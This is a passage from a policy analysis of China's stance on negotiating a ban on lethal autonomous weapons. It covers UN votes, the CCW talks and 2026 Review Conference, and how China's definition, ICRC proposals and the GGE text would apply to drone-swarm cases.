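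China joined the consensus on the report and welcomed it at the preparatory meeting the following week, again without mentioning the five characteristics, as the United Nations transcript shows. China could accept the report without giving up its own definition because the group described LAWS in general, while the five characteristics identify the ones China would prohibit. The 2022 paper remains China's fullest account of what it would ban. The question of whether choosing a type of target counts as human intervention could come up again if states negotiate that ban.

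## China's votes and its part in the negotiations

China says it supports negotiating a binding treaty on LAWS "when the conditions are mature", but it abstained on UN General Assembly resolutions about the weapons in 2023 and 2025. Russia voted against both resolutions, and the United States voted against the 2025 one. In November 2026, the CCW's Review Conference dropped the word "negotiate" from its decision. Published accounts named Russia and the United States as the main opponents of a treaty. The most detailed account does not mention China, so it doesn't show whether China backed or opposed a treaty.

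### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly votes on a disarmament resolution twice. Its First Committee, in which every member state has a seat, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. In the table, "not stated" means the published result gives a total without that detail.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
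| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Not stated |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Not stated |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

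The first resolution asked for very little. It stressed an urgent need to address the concerns that the weapons raise and asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views, according to the UN press release reproduced in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). China still abstained, as did North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly. This request did not commit anyone to negotiate, so a worry about negotiating too early is unlikely to be China's only reason. China may also have disliked giving the Assembly a role in a subject that it wanted to keep in the CCW.

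The 2024 resolution went further by arranging talks in New York open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists China among the states that explained their votes, but does not include China's vote or explanation. China took part in the New York talks and was among the first delegations to speak on the opening day, 12 May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

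The 2025 resolution is the most revealing because it supported work in the forum China prefers. Its main paragraph, in the draft published by the UN, calls on CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiations". The paragraph sets no deadline and leaves open whether the result should be binding. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes the 156 states that voted for the resolution in committee as supporting urgent action on a binding instrument, which goes further than the paragraph does.

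China abstained in the committee, as Mako reports, and again in the full Assembly on 1 December. The other abstainers were Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Russia and the United States voted against, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea.

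The official library entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) appears to contradict this by listing China and Russia among the resolution's additional sponsors, but the list probably belongs to a different resolution. Russia voted against this one, and the list comes from the record of the 51st plenary meeting, although the vote took place at the 52nd.

States also voted separately on parts of the 2025 text. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that 14 states abstained in the full Assembly on the paragraph about future negotiations, twice as many as on the whole resolution. The list does not name them. It shows that China explained its vote in the committee, but not what China said, so China's reasons for abstaining can only be inferred.

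The same day, the Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI in general, which arranged informal exchanges in Geneva but did not call for negotiations. Russia and the United States voted against that one too, but China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. China therefore seems less wary of discussing military AI at the UN than of endorsing a step towards a treaty on autonomous weapons.

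The First Committee voted again in October 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour, but that number does not show how China voted. An abstention would match China's votes in 2023 and 2025. A larger total is not evidence of how China voted, because totals depend partly on attendance. For example, the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that the number in favour rose from 161 to 166 between the two votes in 2024, as five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes.

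Earlier in October, Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, addressed the same committee. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that he listed four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. "Differentiated regulation" fits China's wish to treat unacceptable and acceptable weapons differently. The article does not report any mention of a treaty on autonomous weapons, though it may have left out part of the speech.

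### What "mature conditions" means

China's fullest recent statement of its condition for negotiating a binding instrument is a speech that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2025, about a week before the committee's vote. China supports negotiating one "when the conditions are mature", and "prior to this" it wants consensus on the "working characterisations" (a description of the weapons under discussion) and "the scope of the regulation" (what the rules would apply to).

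In 2018, China announced that it wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol, without saying that conditions had to be ripe first. By 2024, according to Mako, it was saying it wanted to do so "when conditions are ripe".

It makes sense to settle the description of the weapons first, because two governments could otherwise both vote to negotiate a ban and then spend years discovering that they had agreed to different things. One might think the talks concern any drone that hunts radar trucks without further human action, while the other thinks they concern only weapons that nobody can stop and that learn in unexpected ways.

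Scope is harder to settle in advance, because deciding it is a large part of the negotiation. It includes which drones to prohibit, which to restrict, and whether to cover production as well as use. Requiring states to agree on scope first could therefore delay formal negotiations until they had already done most of the bargaining.

The condition also requires consensus, so any single state, including China, can keep it from being met. The speech does not explain who would judge whether conditions were mature, or what evidence would count. China could therefore claim in any year that conditions were not mature, and nobody could prove it wrong.

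Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties but far short of the consensus that China asks for.

In September 2026 the GGE met part of China's condition by agreeing on a description of LAWS. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced that "128 states have reached consensus", in a message quoted by The Express Tribune. Those 128 states are the entire membership of the CCW. Consensus requires only that no party object, so the governments did not necessarily each declare support. Automated Decision Research had recorded national statements from only 53 states by the last morning of the talks.

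China welcomed the report a week later. It could no longer easily argue that states had no shared description, but it could still say that they disagreed about the scope of the rules.

### Why China prefers the CCW

China (2025) calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for discussing LAWS in its working paper for the annual meeting of the convention's parties. China praises the convention's role in dealing with indiscriminate weapons and asks for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns. It also asks states to keep "adhering to consensus-building" and to let all countries take part equally.

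The CCW's consensus rule protects China from a treaty text it dislikes, because China can block a decision there or let another state do it. In the General Assembly, a majority could start negotiations over China's objection. The paper presents consensus as a matter of equal participation and does not mention this advantage, but any government developing autonomous drones would see it.

China also has a practical reason to prefer the CCW, which includes the major military powers. States that wanted bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions made treaties outside it, and the United States joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might bind China but not its main rival, and even a Chinese government that sincerely wanted a treaty would have reason to avoid that outcome.

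Other governments also want to keep the talks in the CCW. In November 2025 the United Kingdom, speaking for itself and 14 other states, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Sweden, insisted that any future negotiations take place there, according to an automatic transcript from UN Transcripts. Thirteen of these 15 states do not appear among those that opposed the resolution or abstained on it in December. A state could therefore hold this preference and still support the 2025 resolution, so the preference alone does not explain China's abstention.

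In its paper, China supports the GGE in "continuing its discussions" and hopes for "substantive progress as soon as possible", but it doesn't mention negotiations or a binding instrument on LAWS. It had mentioned both in New York a month earlier. The paper covers the whole work of the CCW in two pages, so the omission may only reflect a lack of space, but the annual meeting in Geneva was where a request to negotiate would have counted.

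### What China said about the GGE's text

In an October 2025 speech, China welcomed the "substantive discussions and progress" in the GGE without supporting or opposing any particular passage. Mako found that during the group's sessions that year, China kept insisting that weapons must remain under human control.

China's comments in March 2026 were more specific. It supported the passage on identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but wanted to discuss or delete the sentence on target parameters that people set in advance.

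China wanted states to agree on the description first, but on this point it was itself contesting that description. Many delegations argued over the wording, and China accepted the group's compromise in September.

China was not among the most frequent speakers in March 2026. Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries that spoke at least five times, led by Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil, and China is not among the 25 it names. The number of speeches is a poor measure of influence, because delegations also bargain in private. But a state impatient for a treaty would probably have spoken more often, and a state determined to weaken the text in public might have too.

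### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, so the Review Conference had to decide what came next. Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday, 16 November, according to Løvold. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

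At the start of the week, a clear majority of states favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Løvold describes how the proposal became weaker.

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
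| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably become a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

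Most of the weakening happened before the change of verb. By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had already given up the promise of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the "prohibitions and restrictions" that Guterres had called for. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow negotiations of any kind.

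The word "elaborate" left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and it let Russia avoid agreeing to negotiate. Even if states finish a text by 2028, they can adopt it as a binding protocol only by consensus, so any of them could object at that stage as well.

The Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (2026) blames the weak result on opposition from big arms-producing countries "like the US and Russia". Its summary does not name China, which is also a big arms producer. Løvold recounts the bargaining almost hour by hour but does not mention China either. He refers to a "pro-treaty majority" without listing its members.

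Several explanations fit this silence. China may have supported the proposal without saying much, or it may have raised an unreported objection to a few words in the closed meeting. It may have waited, knowing that Russia would object anyway. The final text is compatible with China's stated position because it keeps the work in the CCW, requires consensus and does not start formal negotiations before states agree on scope. China therefore had no obvious reason to block the text, but this does not show that it supported it.

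A statement by China explaining its vote or position would be better evidence than any inference from the outcome, but neither Løvold's article nor the news summaries quote one. Journalists tend to report on delegations that cause a crisis, so a government that accepts each new compromise will rarely appear in their reports, whatever it would have preferred.

### Compared with Russia and the United States

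Russia rejects the purpose of a treaty. In its explanation of vote in November 2025, it told the First Committee that existing humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS and needs no modernisation. It opposed "artificial bans" on using and developing LAWS, and argued that these weapons could make fewer errors than systems that people operate. Russia also objected to ethical requirements, which it considered subjective.

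The American objections were more about procedure. The United States told the committee that it strongly supported the GGE and was open to further discussion of a "future instrument and other measures". It opposed the resolution because the paragraph on negotiations went beyond what CCW parties had agreed, and because the Assembly would take up the subject again before the outcome of the Review Conference was known. Løvold blames the United States and one other state for blocking legal rules at that conference a year later.

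| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in the full Assembly, December 2025 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| New binding rules | In favour once conditions are mature | Sees no need | Open to discussing an instrument, without committing to a binding one |
| Preferred forum | CCW | CCW | CCW |
| Review Conference, November 2026 | Not mentioned in Løvold's account | Reportedly objected to "negotiate" | Worked to weaken the text, according to Løvold |

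China is the only one of the three that says it supports a new binding treaty in principle. Its narrow definition limits what that treaty would prohibit, but China has supported some prohibition for most of the past decade, whereas Russia argues against any such treaty.

One reading of this record is that China's willingness is real but conditional. It has stated its preconditions, accepted the GGE's description in September 2026 when it could have blocked it, and abstained on the Assembly's resolutions when it could have opposed them. Even if China wanted a treaty very much, it would have reason to insist on including its rivals, because a ban on use is only worth having if they obey it too.

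Mako is more sceptical. He calls China's stance "undeniably comfortable" and expects no real change without outside pressure. On this reading, China can speak in favour of a treaty because Russia and the United States will prevent one. China then gains credit with the many governments that want a ban, without the PLA having to give anything up.

China's abstention in 2025 fits best with a government that accepts a treaty in principle, does not want one soon and wants to decide for itself when the time has come. If China had only wanted credit, voting in favour would have been the easiest way to get it, since 164 states did so and the resolution was not binding. A government eager to create the right conditions for a treaty would have had little reason to abstain on a text that asked states to finish the groundwork in the CCW.

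The talks leading up to 2028 may be a better test. Now that states have agreed on a description of LAWS, China could say what scope it would accept, or submit a draft protocol against the weapons it already calls unacceptable. It could do either without Russian or American consent. If Russia and the United States dropped their objections, China would have to accept a binding text or block it openly.

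## Whether the described swarms would be banned under China's own definition

China's proposed ban would not cover any swarm that Chinese sources describe. It would probably not cover even a swarm that kept choosing targets after losing contact with its operator, because a banned weapon must have all five of the characteristics China lists, and losing contact can give a swarm only two of them. Such a swarm would still fail China's conditions for an acceptable weapon, because nobody could suspend it.

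### Three cases and five characteristics

An operator was at work when CCTV showed Atlas striking a command vehicle in March 2026. If jamming cut a swarm off from its operator after a person had approved an attack on a radar truck, the swarm might finish that attack and stop, or it might go on to attack any other radar truck it found in the area. The second case is hypothetical, because no public source shows a Chinese swarm programmed to do this.

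The results depend on when a task begins, which China does not define. In the table, each attack counts as a separate task, because that reading is the most likely to lead to a ban.

| Characteristic | Atlas, operator in contact | Contact lost after a person approved the target | Contact lost, swarm goes on selecting targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes: the drones can carry strike munitions | Yes: the drones carry explosives | Yes: the drones carry explosives |
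| Autonomy | Unknown: CCTV did not show what the operator decided | No: a person approved the attack | Yes: nobody takes part in the new attacks |
| No way to terminate | Unknown: no account mentions a stop command | Unknown: the operator could stop the attack at first, but not after the link failed | Yes: each new attack starts when nobody can stop it |
| Indiscriminate killing | No: it picked out one of three similar targets | No: it attacks one approved truck | No: it looks only for radar trucks |
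| Evolution | Unknown: CETC has not published what Atlas learns, or when | Unknown: this depends on the software | Unknown: this depends on the software |
| **Banned?** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

A weapon falls outside the ban if it lacks even one of the characteristics in China's definition, so better information about Atlas's stop command or its learning would not change the conclusion. Jamming can change whether a person takes part in an attack and whether anyone can stop it, but it does not affect a drone's explosive charge, its description of the target or its ability to learn.

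If the whole mission counted as one task, jamming would matter even less, because a minute of human control at the start would keep the swarm from being autonomous under China's definition.

Of the five characteristics in China's definition, indiscriminate killing is the only one the hypothetical swarm seems clearly to lack, and even that is open to argument. China defines it as killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A swarm that looks only for radar trucks takes account of targets, but it may ignore conditions, for example by striking a truck when a bus has stopped beside it. The word "and" suggests that a weapon must ignore all three to meet the definition. If ignoring one were enough, the swarm would have four of the five characteristics, and the ban would cover it only if it also learned beyond human expectations.

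International humanitarian law is also unclear about how specific a target must be. According to SIPRI (2023), users must be able to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective", but there is disagreement about whether a class of targets can count as one. If it can, "any radar truck in the valley" could be specific enough.

### The requirement that people can suspend the weapon

China says an acceptable weapon "can be suspended by human beings at any time". Atlas might meet this condition while its operator is in contact with the swarm, if a stop command exists and reaches every drone. Atlas would also have to be reliable and comply with humanitarian law, and nobody has published the evidence needed to judge that.

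Both swarms that have lost contact fail the conditions for acceptable weapons, even the one that only finishes an approved attack, because nobody can suspend an attack while the link is down. But losing the link does not bring a swarm under the ban.

A Chinese diplomat could reply that any radio link can fail, so a literal reading would rule out almost every remotely operated weapon, and that "can be suspended" describes the weapon's design rather than every minute of its use. This reading is reasonable and fits China's 2021 request that countries make "efforts" to ensure suspension. But it leaves "at any time" with little meaning, because a swarm could hunt for an hour without human control and still pass if its stop command worked before the jamming.

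A swarm that circles and holds its fire while out of contact avoids the problem, because there is no attack to suspend. An army could get the same result by letting drones attack only while they keep receiving permission. The operator could then stop an attack by withholding permission. Jamming, which would block an ordinary stop command, would also end the attack because it would block the permission.

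### Whether preset limits count as human control

People can set limits before launch that work without a communications link, such as a maximum time, a boundary on the map or an automatic return. If a timer counted as a "way to terminate the operation", so would an empty battery, and no drone would be impossible to terminate. The characteristic makes sense only if it refers to people stopping the weapon at a moment they choose.

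Suppose the swarm loses contact at the start of a 20-minute hunt, and a bus stops beside a radar truck four minutes later. The time limit does not protect the passengers for the remaining 16 minutes. A boundary may protect the next village, but not the bus, which is inside the valley. An automatic return protects the passengers if it begins as soon as contact fails, but it may come too late if the drones wait ten minutes before turning back.

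An immediate return is therefore the only one of these limits that works as a suspension, although software carries it out. The others limit how much harm the swarm can do but do not give anyone control over a particular attack.

Governments disagree about whether such limits are enough. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, explains the distinction Pakistan's delegation drew in September 2025 between human judgement and human control. Judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control is the ability to act on that judgement by starting, stopping or changing an attack. The article's examples of control are setting the weapon's range, its operating time and the features of its targets. On this account, a preset limit counts as control, but the judgement behind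 it may have been made hours before the drone strikes.

Türkiye accepts less human control. According to a United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate said just before the GGE adopted its report that the text does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that it permits autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. The delegate's examples were self-protection and navigation, which are much easier to accept than choosing whom to attack.

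The legal duty to verify targets is a reason to want more than limits. Sari (2026), a working paper from the University of Exeter, divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and establishing which person or object is the target. Sari concludes that people cannot complete all four when they activate the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* illustrates why. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military targets does not establish whether the object a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

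An officer who enters "radar truck" as the target has decided that radar trucks are lawful targets, but nobody has checked whether the vehicle under the trees is one. Confining the swarm to a smaller area only reduces the number of mistakes. If the software would wrongly label five of the 100 vehicles in a valley, confining the swarm to a fifth of the valley might cut that to one, but the driver of that vehicle would be in as much danger as before.

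### Learning as a capability and as a danger

CETC's September 2026 assessment lists "autonomous learning and evolution" as one of a swarm's five core capabilities. According to Liang, the institute thinks swarms can adapt to intense combat only if all five advance together. China's diplomats list "evolution" as a characteristic of unacceptable weapons. A state company is therefore trying to improve a capability that sounds very similar to one its government warns about.

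The two positions can be consistent. China objects only to learning that exceeds human expectations, and engineers could let the software learn before a mission, test the final version and then lock it. CETC's description of progress through reinforcement learning and repeated contests fits this arrangement but doesn't show that CETC locks the software.

The positions would conflict over what CETC calls the "next frontier", which includes "fully autonomous online evolution". "Online" normally means the software learns while in use. Few people would worry about a swarm that learned to keep formation in a strong wind, but one that gave itself a new kind of target would be hard to distinguish from the weapons China's definition describes.

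Locked software can still behave unexpectedly. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of a program that learns to recognise soldiers with rifles by looking for people holding something long. In combat, it might attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. The program stopped learning before the mission, but people discover what it learned only afterwards. China's definition refers to learning "through interaction with the environment" and leaves open whether a simulation counts as an environment. If it does, even a locked swarm could have the fifth characteristic.

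China has encouraged more specific criteria for evolution, and a definition of predictability that the GGE heard in September 2026 could be a starting point. According to Hankyoreh 21, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined predictability as reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Testers could write down what they expect a swarm to do in a hundred situations, run the tests and count the results that differ. They could repeat the tests after a mission to see whether its behaviour had changed.

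Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that it wanted predictable weapons, not absolutely predictable ones. The final report does not mention predictability.

### One drone or the whole swarm

China's definition refers to "weapons platforms" and "the device", which suggests a single drone. But CETC describes a swarm as one "intelligent cluster combat system", and CCTV counts the command vehicle and the support vehicle as parts of Atlas. Whether the definition is applied to one drone or to the whole system affects the assessment of every characteristic it lists.

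| Characteristic | If the weapon is one drone | If the weapon is the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Unarmed scouts and jammers are exempt | Scouts and jammers belong to a lethal weapon |
| Autonomy | A drone may act alone even while the operator directs others | Directing a single drone may count as human intervention in the whole attack |
| No way to terminate | Ten drones beyond radio range may be unstoppable | The operator can still stop the other 30 |
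| Indiscriminate killing | A drone sent to a scout's coordinates may hit whatever is there | The scout's selection of the target counts |
| Evolution | Each drone's software may be fixed | Drones may develop new tactics together |

Neither treating the whole swarm as the weapon nor treating each drone as a separate weapon always makes the ban wider. Treating the swarm as the weapon extends the ban to the scout drones, but it also lets one brief human action exempt 96 drones.

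In the hypothetical swarm, a scout might find a vehicle and an armed drone might then fly to its coordinates. Judged alone, the armed drone is lethal, acts without a person and cannot be stopped. It is arguably also indiscriminate, because it does not check what it hits, but it does not evolve if its software is fixed. Judged as a whole, the swarm might learn new tactics beyond human expectations, but it does not kill indiscriminately, because the scout selects the target. The drone and the swarm therefore each have at most four of the five characteristics, though not the same four. A government that could switch between judging the drone and judging the swarm from one characteristic to the next could keep both outside the ban.

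CETC also describes swarms as "driven by collective emergence", meaning group behaviour that arises as the drones respond to each other. This behaviour can surprise people even if nothing in the swarm learns. For example, forty drones might all avoid one hillside and crowd over a village without being programmed to. The fifth characteristic in China's definition covers surprises that come from learning, so it would not cover this behaviour.

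Assessing the swarm as a whole makes more sense than assessing each drone separately when the drones depend on each other to find and strike targets. If a scout drone mislabels a timber lorry and an armed drone destroys it, inspecting either drone alone would miss part of the cause. The GGE took a similar approach in its September 2026 report, which describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".

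Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair thought the new words meant the same, but Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, doubts this. In a network, the parts that find, check and attack a target may change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to determine in advance what belongs to the weapon. The same is true of a swarm whose drones switch roles. Sari adds that states might have to include sensors in their legal reviews merely because those sensors could supply data to an autonomous weapon. China says an autonomous scout raises no humanitarian concerns if its autonomy plays no part in the kill chain, but on this reading the scout could be part of a LAWS.

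### The same swarms under two other standards

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would judge an autonomous weapon largely by what it attacks. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using LAWS that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target descriptions represent people. It would restrict other LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That would rule out attacking a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which is military only by use. An autonomous weapon might still attack the bus later, when it may be carrying schoolchildren.

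The ICRC also wanted to keep the draft GGE rule against using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, but states deleted it in September. Israel argued that the law requires attackers to reasonably assess the expected harm using the information available before an attack, not to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States considered the rule redundant. Austria replied that the rule had been in the text for a long time without objection and reflected existing law. If Austria is right, deleting the rule does not make such attacks legal, but it makes the GGE text less useful for judging them.

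The wording on human control changed in the same week. The June draft required "human judgement and control", and the final report requires "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that preferred the older order, because the new one might allow a machine to exercise the control. Greece also preferred the older order but accepted the change because, in its view, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to UN transcripts. The chair later told the CCW's preparatory committee that the requirement serves to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to a UN transcript.

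According to Hankyoreh 21, states also removed a cap on the number of attacks a LAWS may carry out by itself and a rule against materially changing its targets or mission limits without human approval. The approval rule would have mattered for swarms that reassign leftover drones to newly found trucks.

The next table applies these standards to the three cases, and to a version of the hypothetical swarm that hunts soldiers instead of trucks.

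| Case | China's proposed ban | China's conditions for acceptable weapons | ICRC proposals | GGE text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, operator in contact | Not banned | Unknown | Probably not banned, since a command vehicle is military by nature | Permitted if people exercise control and judgement and the attack is lawful |
| Contact lost after a person approved a radar truck | Not banned | Fails while the link is down | Not banned, unless nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Probably permitted, since a person judged the target |
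| Contact lost, swarm goes on selecting radar trucks | Not banned | Fails while the link is down | The target is permitted, but the effects may rule the attack out | Disputed |
| Contact lost, swarm goes on selecting soldiers | Not banned | Fails while the link is down | Banned | Disputed |

How the GGE draft applies to the two hunting swarms depends on what a person has to judge. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft for requiring oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human can assess whether the law is being followed. A commander can assess the whole mission before launch, but nobody can assess the attack on a particular truck if the swarm finds it after contact is lost. The assessment before launch might be enough under Türkiye's reading. Under Pakistan's distinction, nobody could answer the questions that make up human judgement when the swarm selects the truck.

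The ICRC's proposals are less strict than China's conditions for acceptable weapons in one respect. A swarm that hunts radar trucks in an empty desert could satisfy the proposals even with its communications link down, because the targets are military by nature and there is nobody else to hurt. China's conditions rule out such a swarm for as long as nobody can suspend it.

The ICRC is much stricter when the targets are soldiers. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because some of those people may be civilians, wounded or trying to surrender. Restoring the link might make the swarm acceptable to China, because an operator could then suspend it, but the ICRC's ban would still apply.
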